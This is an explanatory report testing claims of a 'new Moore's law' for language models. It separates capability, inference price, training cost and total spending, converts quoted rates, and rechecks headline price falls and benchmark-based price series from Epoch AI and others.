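# Is there a new Moore's law for language models? The evidence on rising capability and falling costs

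## What the claim says and how to do its arithmetic

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT made these models widely known in late 2022. Since then, the best models have become far more capable, and the price of any given level of ability has dropped steeply. Company leaders, investors and commentators often call these trends a new Moore's law, after the engineer Gordon Moore's 1965 rule of thumb about computer chips. The fullest version of the claim is that a new generation of models arrives every one to two years, while the cost of training and running a model of given ability falls by a fixed factor about every eighteen months.

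People who compare progress in language models to Moore's law refer to quite different quantities, and the rates they quote range from a doubling in eighteen months to a tenfold change in twelve. To test the claim, we first have to specify which quantity is changing and by how much.

### Training, inference and tests

Developers train a model by running a very large computation that adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. They pay for training before anyone uses the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which costs money each time. Firms charge for inference by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of a word. They usually quote prices per million tokens, with a higher price for the text the model produces than for the text the customer sends.

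Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Competing firms can then run these open-weight models and sell access to them, which pushes prices towards the cost of the computing. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and has more freedom to set the price. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable available at the time. Since September 2024 most frontier models have been reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Customers pay for the tokens in those steps too, so their bills can rise while the price per token falls.

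Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Three come up often in arguments about cost. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for anyone outside the field, even with a search engine. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. For each one, a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

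### What Moore observed

In April 1965 Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast in the magazine *Electronics* that manufacturers might economically fit 65,000 components on one silicon chip by 1975, which required a doubling every year. In 1975 he reported that the industry had managed it, and lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, an article for the law's fiftieth anniversary. The lower rate held up well, from 2,300 transistors in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 8 billion in an Nvidia chip in 2015. That is growth of 41% a year, which is a doubling every two years because 1.41 squared is almost exactly 2.

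The eighteen-month figure comes from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel. House reasoned that transistors were getting better as well as more numerous, and concluded that chip performance would double every eighteen months. Moore was adamant that the figure was not his, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* adds that he never formally agreed to the change. The eighteen-month figure therefore describes chip performance, not the transistor count that the two-year version describes. Nearly everyone who compares language models with Moore's law uses House's number.

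No law of physics fixed either rate. Intel's web page *Moore's Law* describes an empirical observation that became a target for the company and its competitors. Chipmakers planned around the expected doubling and spent what it took to keep up, which helped make the forecast come true. Moore said in 2003 that no exponential change continues forever.

Moore's original observation was also about price. Transistor counts doubled with little rise in the cost of the chip, so two years later a customer could buy twice as many transistors for about the same money. But capability can rise without costs falling, as eventually happened with chips. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, while the number of transistors on the best chips kept rising.

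### The versions in print

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has repeated one version of the claim at several events. At the company's Build conference in May 2024, he contrasted Moore's law, with a doubling every 15 or 18 months, with AI systems that were doubling every six, as Channel Futures' *Nadella at Microsoft Build* reported. His word for what was doubling has changed between speeches. It was "performance" in October 2024 (Nadella, 2024, *Berlin Germany AI Tour Keynote*) and again on 19 November (Nadella, 2024, *Ignite KEY01 Full Transcript*), but "capacity" by January 2025 (Nadella, 2025, *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote*). In its headline for *Microsoft Ignite*, Computer Weekly changed the November remark to a doubling of "capabilities", which is a much larger claim.

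Nadella gave no test or unit with the figure, but he probably meant computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, that the computation used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. That is close to Nadella's six months, and his remarks concerned scaling laws, the observed regularities that link a model's performance to the computation and data behind it. But doubling the computation does not double a model's ability, so if he meant computing power, the doubling is a poor measure of what users get. Nadella also told the Ignite audience that scaling laws are empirical observations, as Moore's law was, and that some scepticism about them is healthy.

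The best-known version of the claim about price came a week before that speech, on 12 November 2024. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) claimed that the cost of a model "of equivalent performance" falls tenfold every year. "LLMflation" refers to the growing number of tokens that a fixed sum buys. The main evidence was that the price of the cheapest model scoring at least 42 on MMLU fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.06 three years later. At a score of 83, the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, the price had fallen 62-fold since March 2023. Appenzeller warned that the decline might slow because it had several separate causes, including better chips, smaller models and competition between sellers of open-weight models. The fall in computing costs during the PC era was easier to extrapolate because it rested largely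 on shrinking transistors.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the same rate in *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025. Altman (2025) wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, whereas Moore's law "changed the world at 2x every 18 months". His example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is much steeper than tenfold a year. IT Brief UK reported that, at a town hall in January 2026, he suggested systems at the level of GPT-5.2 could become roughly 100 times cheaper to run by the end of 2027, which is again about tenfold a year.

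LDCloud's *The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* relays an older tweet in which Altman did propose an eighteen-month doubling time, for the amount of intelligence in the universe. The computer scientist Grady Booch asked what on earth he was talking about, and the critic Gary Marcus answered that the amount of hype about AI doubles every eighteen months. The tweet included neither a cost nor a way to measure intelligence.

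In the fullest version of the claim, a new generation arrives every one to two years and costs fall on eighteen-month cycles. Web searches turn up no original source for this version, which may well be a composite. The nearest match for the generation half is a scheme by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School in *Scaling*, published in One Useful Thing in September 2024. Mollick sorted frontier models into a first generation from 2022, a second from 2023–24 and a third that he expected in 2025–26, and stressed that the labels were his own simplification. Each generation needs about ten times the computation of the one before, and training costs rise tenfold with it rather than falling, from $10 million or less to $100 million or more and then to a billion.

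The closest recent match for the cost half of the claim is a forecast by the consultancy Gartner (2026). It predicted in March 2026 that running a trillion-parameter model would cost providers over 90% less by 2030 than in 2025. A tenfold fall over five years is a halving about every eighteen months. But Gartner held the model's size fixed, and a model of that size will presumably be more capable in 2030 than in 2025, so the cost of a fixed level of ability should fall faster.

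### Four quantities under one name

These versions describe four different things.

One measure of progress is the ability of the best model at a given date, whatever it costs. Ability has no natural unit, so it is unclear what doubling it means. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best open-weight model that fits on a laptop went from 10 to 47 points on a combined index of benchmarks in 24 months. The article treats this as 2.23 doublings, one every 10.7 months, which is more than twice the pace of Moore's law. The arithmetic is correct, but a test score, unlike a number of transistors, has a fixed maximum. A model that answers half the questions correctly can double its score only once, however much it improves. Epoch AI avoids the problem by stating progress on its own index as points added per year.

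Another quantity is the price of using a fixed ability. The analyst chooses a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and follows that price over time. Appenzeller and Altman were both talking about this quantity. The result depends on the unit being priced. A price per token doesn't reflect that newer models often use many more tokens for the same job. Gartner estimates that agents, programs that work through a task in many steps, use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot. Some researchers therefore count the cost of running the entire benchmark. In *Building abundant intelligence*, OpenAI goes further and argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, errors and human supervision.

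The cost of training a model to a fixed ability is also separate, since a developer pays it once and customers never see it directly. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimated that the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard halved every 16 months, close to the eighteen-month cycle. Matching a well-known program of 2012 took 44 times less computation at the end of the period studied than at its start. The estimate predates ChatGPT and covers only image recognition, so it is a precedent for the claim about language models but not evidence for it.

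Similar rates for training and for use can be mistaken for confirmation of each other. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes three published estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is a coincidence, because the first two are for training efficiency and the third is for inference efficiency.

The last measure is the total cost of training and running the best model, which has been rising. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the price of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

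Altman's essay describes both falling prices and rising spending, though people who quote it tend to mention only the falling prices. His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in ability therefore requires multiplying the resources, so steady progress at the frontier requires exponentially growing spending unless methods and chips improve fast enough to cover the difference. Altman accepted this implication and saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. The analogy with Moore's law is weakest here, because Moore's law didn't require chip buyers to spend exponentially more.

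### Converting between rates

Some writers give a halving time and others an annual factor, and the two are easy to misjudge against each other. Suppose a cost falls by the same factor F every year. After t months it has fallen by F raised to the power t/12. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 12 × ln 2 is about 8.32. In the other direction, the annual factor is 2 raised to the power (12 / halving time). The same formulas give doubling times for quantities that grow.

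| Rate as stated | Annual factor | Halving time | Total fall in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 24 months | 1.41× | 24 months | 2.8× |
| Halves every 18 months | 1.59× | 18 months | 4× |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8× | 8 months | 23× |
| Halves every 6 months | 4× | 6 months | 64× |
| Tenfold every 18 months | 4.6× | 5.4 months | 100× |
| Tenfold every year | 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× |

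A "fixed factor" every eighteen months could mean any of these rates, because the claim doesn't specify the factor. If the factor is two, a task that costs $100 today will cost $25 in three years. If it is ten, the task will cost $1. Both rates fit the claim, even though evidence that supports one would refute the other.

When several causes act together, their annual factors multiply, so halving times cannot simply be added or averaged. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, which is about the pace of Moore's law and far short of tenfold a year. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a task threefold a year, the cost of the task would fall about 4.5-fold a year (1.49 × 3). Training computation at the frontier grows fivefold a year, and dividing that by 1.49 implies that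 training cost grows about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate figure of 3.5.

The formula assumes a constant annual factor, but it gives an answer whether or not that assumption holds. Appenzeller's figures, which show the price falling from $60 to $0.06 in three years, give a rate of exactly tenfold a year. The result would be the same if the price had stayed at $60 for 35 months and dropped to $0.06 in the last one, so establishing a trend requires prices from dates in between.

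## Headline comparisons between two models

Most quoted figures for falling AI prices compare the list price of an older model with that of a newer model that supposedly matches it. The prices are public, so anyone can redo the arithmetic, but the results depend heavily on the choice of models and dates. For one famous pair, replacing the newer model with its smaller version changes the estimated annual price drop from less than 5-fold to more than 40-fold.

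### GPT-4 to GPT-4o: 150-fold

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman reported a 150-fold price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o but gave no prices. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4* lists $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 until August 2024, when OpenAI cut the prices to $2.50 and $10, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. The largest drop between these prices is 12-fold, for input. A version of GPT-4 that accepted longer texts cost $60 for input, according to the price-tracking site Changemon, but the drop from that price is still only 24-fold.

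The figure of 150 does fit GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists its price as $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. The table compares each model with GPT-4. The "blend" column is weighted as 80% input tokens and 20% output tokens, so GPT-4 comes to 0.8 × $30 + 0.2 × $60 = $36.

| Model and date of price | Input | Output | Blend | Fall from GPT-4 (input, output, blend) |
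|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $36 | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 | $7 | 6×, 4×, 5× |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | $4 | 12×, 6×, 9× |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.24 | 200×, 100×, 150× |

Altman most likely meant GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, seems to have made the same slip in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026) reported that he compared GPT-4's output price of $60 with a price of 60 cents for "GPT-4o", but 60 cents is the price of GPT-4o mini.

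The difference matters because Altman was illustrating the cost of "a given level of AI", and mini was not clearly at GPT-4's level. It scored 82% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4, but ranked above GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Whether the comparison holds ability constant therefore depends on which test one trusts.

The example also doesn't match the rate Altman attached to it. A 150-fold drop over the 16 months from March 2023 to July 2024 is equivalent to about 43-fold a year, or a halving every 2.2 months. At tenfold a year, the price would have dropped only 22-fold.

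In *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024) had already calculated the price drop for the models that Altman named. Using the same 80/20 blend, Ng found that the price fell from $36 to $4 over 17 months, or about 79% a year. At that rate, the price falls by a factor of 4.7 each year and halves every 5.4 months. Ng also gave a steeper figure, 87% a year, using OpenAI's half-price service for requests that can wait up to 24 hours. The 79% figure is fairer because the 87% figure compares a slower, discounted service with GPT-4's ordinary price.

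### GPT-3.5: 280-fold

Another much-repeated figure comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Working with Epoch AI, the institute looked for the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5's score of 64.8 on MMLU. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, when Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B qualified. The institute described this as a more than 280-fold reduction "in approximately 18 months".

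The ratio is right, but November 2022 to October 2024 is 23 months, not 18. A 280-fold fall is about 43× a year over 18 months (280 to the power 12/18) but about 19× a year over 23 months (280 to the power 12/23), so the error more than doubles the annual factor. It occurs in the chapter's highlights and again in its main text, as "approximately 1.5 years". It also appears on the report's web page, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), in the same sentence as the two dates that contradict it. The popular version of Moore's law has a doubling every 18 months, which is 2.4-fold over 23 months, still a very large gap from 280-fold.

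The annual rate also depends on the starting point. According to Changemon, OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price the AI Index gives for four months earlier. If Turbo was at least as good as the original GPT-3.5 on MMLU, one product launch accounts for a factor of ten in the 286-fold fall. From March 2023, the price fell from $2 to $0.07 in 19 months, or about 8× a year. The same standard and final model therefore give 43×, 19× or 8× a year, depending on whether the counting error is corrected and whether the series starts before Turbo or with it.

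Converting such drops to annual rates exaggerates them when the period is short. Stanford HAI also reported that the price of scoring above 50% on GPQA, the harder science test, fell from $15 in May 2024 to $0.12 that December, when Microsoft's Phi 4 passed that score. That 125-fold drop in seven months equals about 3,900× a year, although Stanford HAI gives a range of 9 to 900× across tasks on the same page. The $15 may also be too high. Stanford HAI says that its prices weight input and output three to one, and GPT-4o, apparently the starting model, cost $7.50 on that basis in May 2024 and $15 for output alone.

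Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold, but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* introduced another error by applying the 280-fold fall to "high-end" models. By October 2024, a GPT-3.5-level model was nearly two years behind the frontier. Stanford HAI's chart of high-end models in early 2025 showed output prices from $2.19 per million tokens for DeepSeek R1 to $60 for OpenAI's o1.

### GPT-3: a thousandfold

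Appenzeller's claim that prices fell tenfold a year rests on a thousandfold drop in three years, from $60 to $0.06, and the arithmetic is correct. He set the threshold at 42 on MMLU to start the series as early as possible. GPT-3, which scored 43.9, was the only publicly available model that met the threshold in November 2021. A threshold of 45 would have excluded GPT-3 and shortened the series.

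But 42 is a low score on a test where guessing earns 25. In November 2024, the cheapest model that scored at least 42 was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Small models are cheap to run, so the price can fall much further at a low threshold than at a high one. At a score of 83, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year. Both rates are close to tenfold a year, which supports the claim better than the thousandfold figure alone.

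The 62-fold fall in price is sensitive to the exact MMLU threshold. GPT-4o mini scored 82 and missed the threshold by one point, a difference no user would notice. Appenzeller gave input and output prices equal weight, which puts GPT-4 at $45 per million tokens and GPT-4o mini at $0.375. With a threshold of 82, the fall would have been at least 120-fold, nearly twice the published figure.

The start date is also debatable. Appenzeller counted from November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public, but the model and its $60 price date from 2020. Counting from mid-2020 lengthens the period from three years to nearly four and a half and lowers the rate from tenfold to about fivefold a year. The earlier date makes more sense for measuring the pace of technical progress, though public access is a sensible starting point for measuring what customers could buy.

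Appenzeller plotted the cheapest qualifying model for every month and judged a tenfold price drop each year a fairly good fit, so the claim rests on more than the two endpoints people usually quote. The prices already mentioned for GPT-3.5 and Turbo, both stronger than GPT-3, give a rough idea of how prices fell between those endpoints. They are upper limits on the lowest qualifying price, since a cheaper model may also have qualified.

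| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60 | |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20 | 3× in 12 months |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2 | 10× in 4 months |
| November 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | $0.06 | 33× in 20 months |

The last row works out to about 8× a year. Tenfold a year is a reasonable average for the whole period, but these prices fell more slowly at the start and end, with one very steep drop in between.

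The later models may not really be equal to GPT-3. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers can train on MMLU questions, by accident or on purpose. A small model trained on those questions could score 42 without matching GPT-3 on other tasks, in which case the price of GPT-3-level ability would have fallen less than a thousandfold.

### GPT-5.6 Luna against GPT-5.5: fivefold in eleven weeks

In July 2026 OpenAI released three models: Sol (the flagship), Terra (the middle model) and Luna (the cheapest). *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of language models, compares Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost $1 for input and $6 for output, a fifth of GPT-5.5's $5 and $30. According to the abstract, Luna matched or beat the older model on most benchmarks of professional work and of agentic work, in which a model carries out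 a task in many steps.

Luna beat GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that Kaliaperumal compared and lost on the other 14. The claim that Luna matches GPT-5.5 is based on ten of these benchmarks, of which Luna won seven. One of the seven, GraphWalks, tests work with very long texts, and OpenAI lists it under "long context". The same group includes MRCR, which measures recall from long texts. Luna scored 41.3% on MRCR against GPT-5.5's 81.5%, and Kaliaperumal counted that among Luna's weaknesses. The full table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) has 39 rows with scores for both models, and Luna is ahead on 15 of them, twice by only 0.2 points. Luna wins about two in five in both counts, so it is fairly described as a somewhat weaker model at a much lower price.

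The comparison is also across product tiers. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Luna* places Luna roughly at the level of the "nano" models, the smallest in earlier families. The same launch offers two other pairs to compare, shown here with scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks.

| Model | Launch price (input/output) | Token price against GPT-5.5 | Intelligence Index |
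|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5/$30 | | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | the same | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50/$15 | half | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | a fifth | 51.2 |

OpenAI's prices fell fivefold, halved or stayed the same, depending on which pair of models is compared. Terra is the closest match on this index, so its comparison is the best guide to how prices changed at a fixed level of ability, and it suggests that they halved.

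Token prices also overstate Luna's savings, at least on some work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, OpenAI reported that Luna came close to GPT-5.5's best score at "less than half the estimated cost". If the two models had used the same number of tokens, Luna would have cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5.

Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut to Luna's price, to $0.20 and $1.20. This raised GPT-5.5's launch price from five times Luna's price to 25 times, with no change in either model's scores. Kaliaperumal's review describes its figures as current on 10 August, but it uses the July price.

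That cut shows that a fall in price may not reflect an equal fall in cost. OpenAI credited greater efficiency, citing a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model and a gain of more than 15% in the efficiency of generating tokens. If the two are separate, the combined saving is about 30%. The company also mentioned other improvements without giving numbers, and these may account for the rest of the cut. But it cut Terra's price by only 20% and left Sol's unchanged, which looks more like a commercial decision than a saving shared across the family. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

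Kaliaperumal also calculated a much slower rate. Input prices fell from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 for Luna in 2026, about 60-fold, or roughly 2× a year. Appenzeller started from the same model and price but found a tenfold decline a year. The two results are compatible because Kaliaperumal did not hold ability fixed. Luna is much more capable than GPT-3, whereas Appenzeller's final model only had to match it. A raw price comparison leaves out this improvement, so it understates how fast a fixed level of ability became cheaper.

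The raw figure also depends on which model is the endpoint. At Luna's reduced price, the fall since GPT-3 is 300-fold, or 2.6× a year. OpenAI's price list from autumn 2026 has three GPT-6 models, with input at $0.10 for Luna, $2 for Sol and $10 for Astra. From GPT-3's $60, those are falls of 600-fold, 30-fold and 6-fold. Astra's 6-fold fall over six years is 1.35× a year, a halving every 28 months. By that measure, the price of OpenAI's most expensive general model has fallen more slowly than Moore's law.

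### What two prices can establish

Even for the same models and dates, the size of the price drop depends partly on how input and output prices are combined. GPT-4o mini is 150 times cheaper than GPT-4 on Ng's 80/20 blend, 143 times on Stanford HAI's three-to-one weighting and 120 times on Appenzeller's equal average. The right weighting depends on the job, because summarising long documents uses mostly input, while reasoning models produce a lot of output.

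The comparison also depends on which seller's price is used. In August 2024 the hosting company DeepInfra charged $2.70 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, about 66% less than Microsoft's Azure, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. A series that starts with a developer's list price and ends with the cheapest host's price therefore includes a fall in sellers' margins as well as any technical progress. Customers benefit from both, but margins can't keep falling indefinitely.

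The choice of benchmark matters most when models have uneven strengths. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Luna scored 50.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 40.5%. After the July price cut, OpenAI put Luna's cost per task on that test nearly 99% below Fable 5's. But Luna trailed Fable 5 by almost nine points on the Intelligence Index. A model's score on a single index can also change when the tests are updated. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* shows that Luna scored 51 at launch but only 37 on a later version with different tests. Luna would therefore have met a threshold of 50 in July but not afterwards.

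Two prices can still set a lower limit on the fall. If the later model is at least as good as the earlier one, the old level of ability is available at the later price or less, so the ratio of the two prices is a minimum, provided that nobody sold that level more cheaply at the start. If the later model is worse, the ratio may overstate the fall. On the Intelligence Index, Terra's twofold reduction is a minimum, but Luna's fivefold reduction is not. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) makes a firmer comparison by plotting scores against the cost of completing a task, which accounts for differences in token use. All three new models offered better value for money than GPT-5.5.

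The same reasoning makes Altman's example partly usable. GPT-4 had no rival at its level in March 2023, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 88.7. The price of GPT-4's level of ability on that test therefore fell at least ninefold in 17 months, using Ng's blend. A price that halves every eighteen months would have fallen 1.9-fold. So the slow reading of the claim is wrong for those months, even judging by the pair with the smallest fall.

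## The price of reaching a fixed test score

A fixed-performance price series tracks the lowest price at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. It includes every model that reaches the score, so researchers don't have to choose two models to compare, and it shows both when the price fell and by how much. Several groups have built such series, or similar ones, since 2025. Their estimates range from prices halving about every eighteen months to prices falling 900-fold in a year.

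### Building a series

Epoch AI published the best-known version in March 2025. For a chosen benchmark and score, its researchers went through the models that reached that score in order of release and kept each one that was cheaper than all the earlier ones. They then fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of these prices over time. A line with a slope of b per year means that the price changes by a factor of e^b every year, so a slope of −2.3 is a tenfold fall each year.

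The prices are per million tokens, weighted three parts input to one part output. Epoch AI used the developer's own price where there was one and otherwise the median price across hosting companies. The table shows the price series for a score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the level of the original GPT-4.

| Release | Cheapest model so far | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
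| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

These six prices produce the study's most quoted result, a fall of 40× a year. The decline was very uneven, with a 46-fold drop in the eleven weeks between Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash and then almost no change for seven months. The fitted line starts at $53 and ends at $0.08, so it is steeper than a line between the first and last actual prices, which gives a fall of about 27× a year. The series also includes only record lows, so it can show how fast the price fell but could never have shown a rise.

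### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems, the coding test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Each time a new model set a record on a benchmark, its score became another threshold to track. The price of reaching a threshold fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

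The price of matching the original GPT-4 has fallen at very different rates on different benchmarks, so there is no single rate for "GPT-4-level" AI. The fitted prices in Epoch AI's data imply that the price fell about 16-fold a year on MMLU, 36-fold on HumanEval, 40-fold on GPQA Diamond and nearly 80-fold on Chatbot Arena.

The high end of the range also has less evidence behind it than the low end. The 9× comes from HumanEval, where the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from $3.25 to $0.12 in eighteen months. The 900× comes from the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four prices within seven months, the fewest Epoch AI would accept: $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. The last price is for Microsoft's Phi 4, which scored 53%, exactly the threshold. Epoch AI compared 33 GPQA Diamond scores with a second evaluator's and found an average difference of 2.9 points, so Phi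 4 could easily have missed the threshold. Without it, the next record lows would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same method would have given about 150× a year.

Epoch AI warned that the steepest price declines might not last, because they had all begun after January 2024. When its researchers dropped the earlier data, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year, even at levels of ability that models had reached before 2024. They took this as a sign that the decline had sped up. But price series that cover a short period also tend to produce very high or very low rates, so the 200× figure is a weaker guide to the future than the 50×.

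### Tokens and tasks

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of this study because a price per token would make them look misleadingly cheap. A simple example shows the problem. In August 2024 GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens, and the reasoning model o3-mini cost $4.40 when OpenAI released it in January 2025. Suppose GPT-4o answers a hard question in 500 tokens while o3-mini writes 5,000, most of them intermediate steps. Ignoring the small cost of the input:

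- GPT-4o: 500 × $10 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 cents
- o3-mini: 5,000 × $4.40 / 1,000,000 = 2.2 cents

An answer now costs more than four times as much, even though the price per token has fallen by 56%. A customer who only needed the older model's accuracy would be worse off switching.

The more expensive answer may still be better value if it is right more often. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer. If GPT-4o is right half the time and o3-mini 80% of the time, a correct answer costs 1 cent from GPT-4o (0.5 / 0.5) and 2.75 cents from o3-mini (2.2 / 0.8). GPT-4o is still cheaper, but by a factor of 2.75 rather than 4.4. If GPT-4o were right only one time in ten, its correct answers would cost 5 cents each and o3-mini would be cheaper. The formula assumes that attempts are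 independent, and it leaves out the cost of checking which answers are correct.

### Pricing the whole benchmark

In *The Price of Progress*, revised in March 2026, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on an entire benchmark. They collected prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website and used the cheapest host's price for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. This method can include reasoning models because it counts the cost of their long answers.

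Instead of following one score at a time, they estimated the trend from all scores together with this regression:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

Here t is time in years, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at any one date. The coefficient β₂ is the change in log price per year among models with the same score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Moving from 90% to 95% counts for nearly twice as much as moving from 50% to 60%, which fits how hard the last few questions usually are.

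The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier, which are those that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The mathematics test is a mock version of the AIME, an American competition for school students.

| Benchmark | Annual fall, frontier only (90% interval) | Annual fall, all models (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8× (2.1 to 6.8) |
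| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0× (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7 to 32) | 1.6× (0.4 to 6.9) |

For science questions and mathematics, the intervals exclude prices halving every eighteen months (a 1.59-fold fall per year), with or without the frontier restriction. For software engineering, the intervals are too wide to be informative. With only 13 price points on the frontier, the SWE-bench Verified data are compatible with both a 32-fold annual fall in price and a rise.

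Under this restriction, a new model with the same score as an old one enters the frontier sample only if it is cheaper, so the sample leaves out new models that offer poor value. The result suits a customer who always buys the cheapest adequate model, but it overstates the fall in price for someone who picks a typical new model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the excluded models were aiming for something else, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't cover. They also left out price increases, which mostly happened when cheap hosts stopped offering an old model, even though those hosts' customers did face higher prices.

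A second analysis divided the GPQA Diamond scores into bands and tracked the cheapest models in each. Prices fell 31× a year in the highest band but only 1.7× in the lowest, which is a halving every 16 months. The slower version of the Moore's law claim therefore roughly fits models that score poorly on this test, but it greatly understates how fast prices fell for the best ones.

### Other prices per task

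Some of the fastest cost declines have been on coding tests. WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, and a model has five rounds to write and improve its code for each one. Its developers ran the major models still on sale, going back to mid-2023, and tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score from 5% to 55%. They estimated that the cost of a given score halved about every two months, which is a 64-fold fall per year. Other ways of fitting the trend gave halving times of 1.7 to 2.4 months. On a second coding test, Aider Polyglot, costs halved every one to two and a half months, although that record covers little more than a year.

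The WeirdML developers' own example shows a slower price decline than their pooled trend. Matching GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task in June 2023 and $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B two years later, a 430-fold fall, or about 21× a year. The pooled trend is probably steeper because it includes many higher scores that models had only recently reached, and the price of reaching a score tends to fall fastest soon after a model first reaches it. The developers also applied mid-2025 prices to every model. Closed models rarely change price, so this makes little difference for them, but open-weight models may have cost more when they were new.

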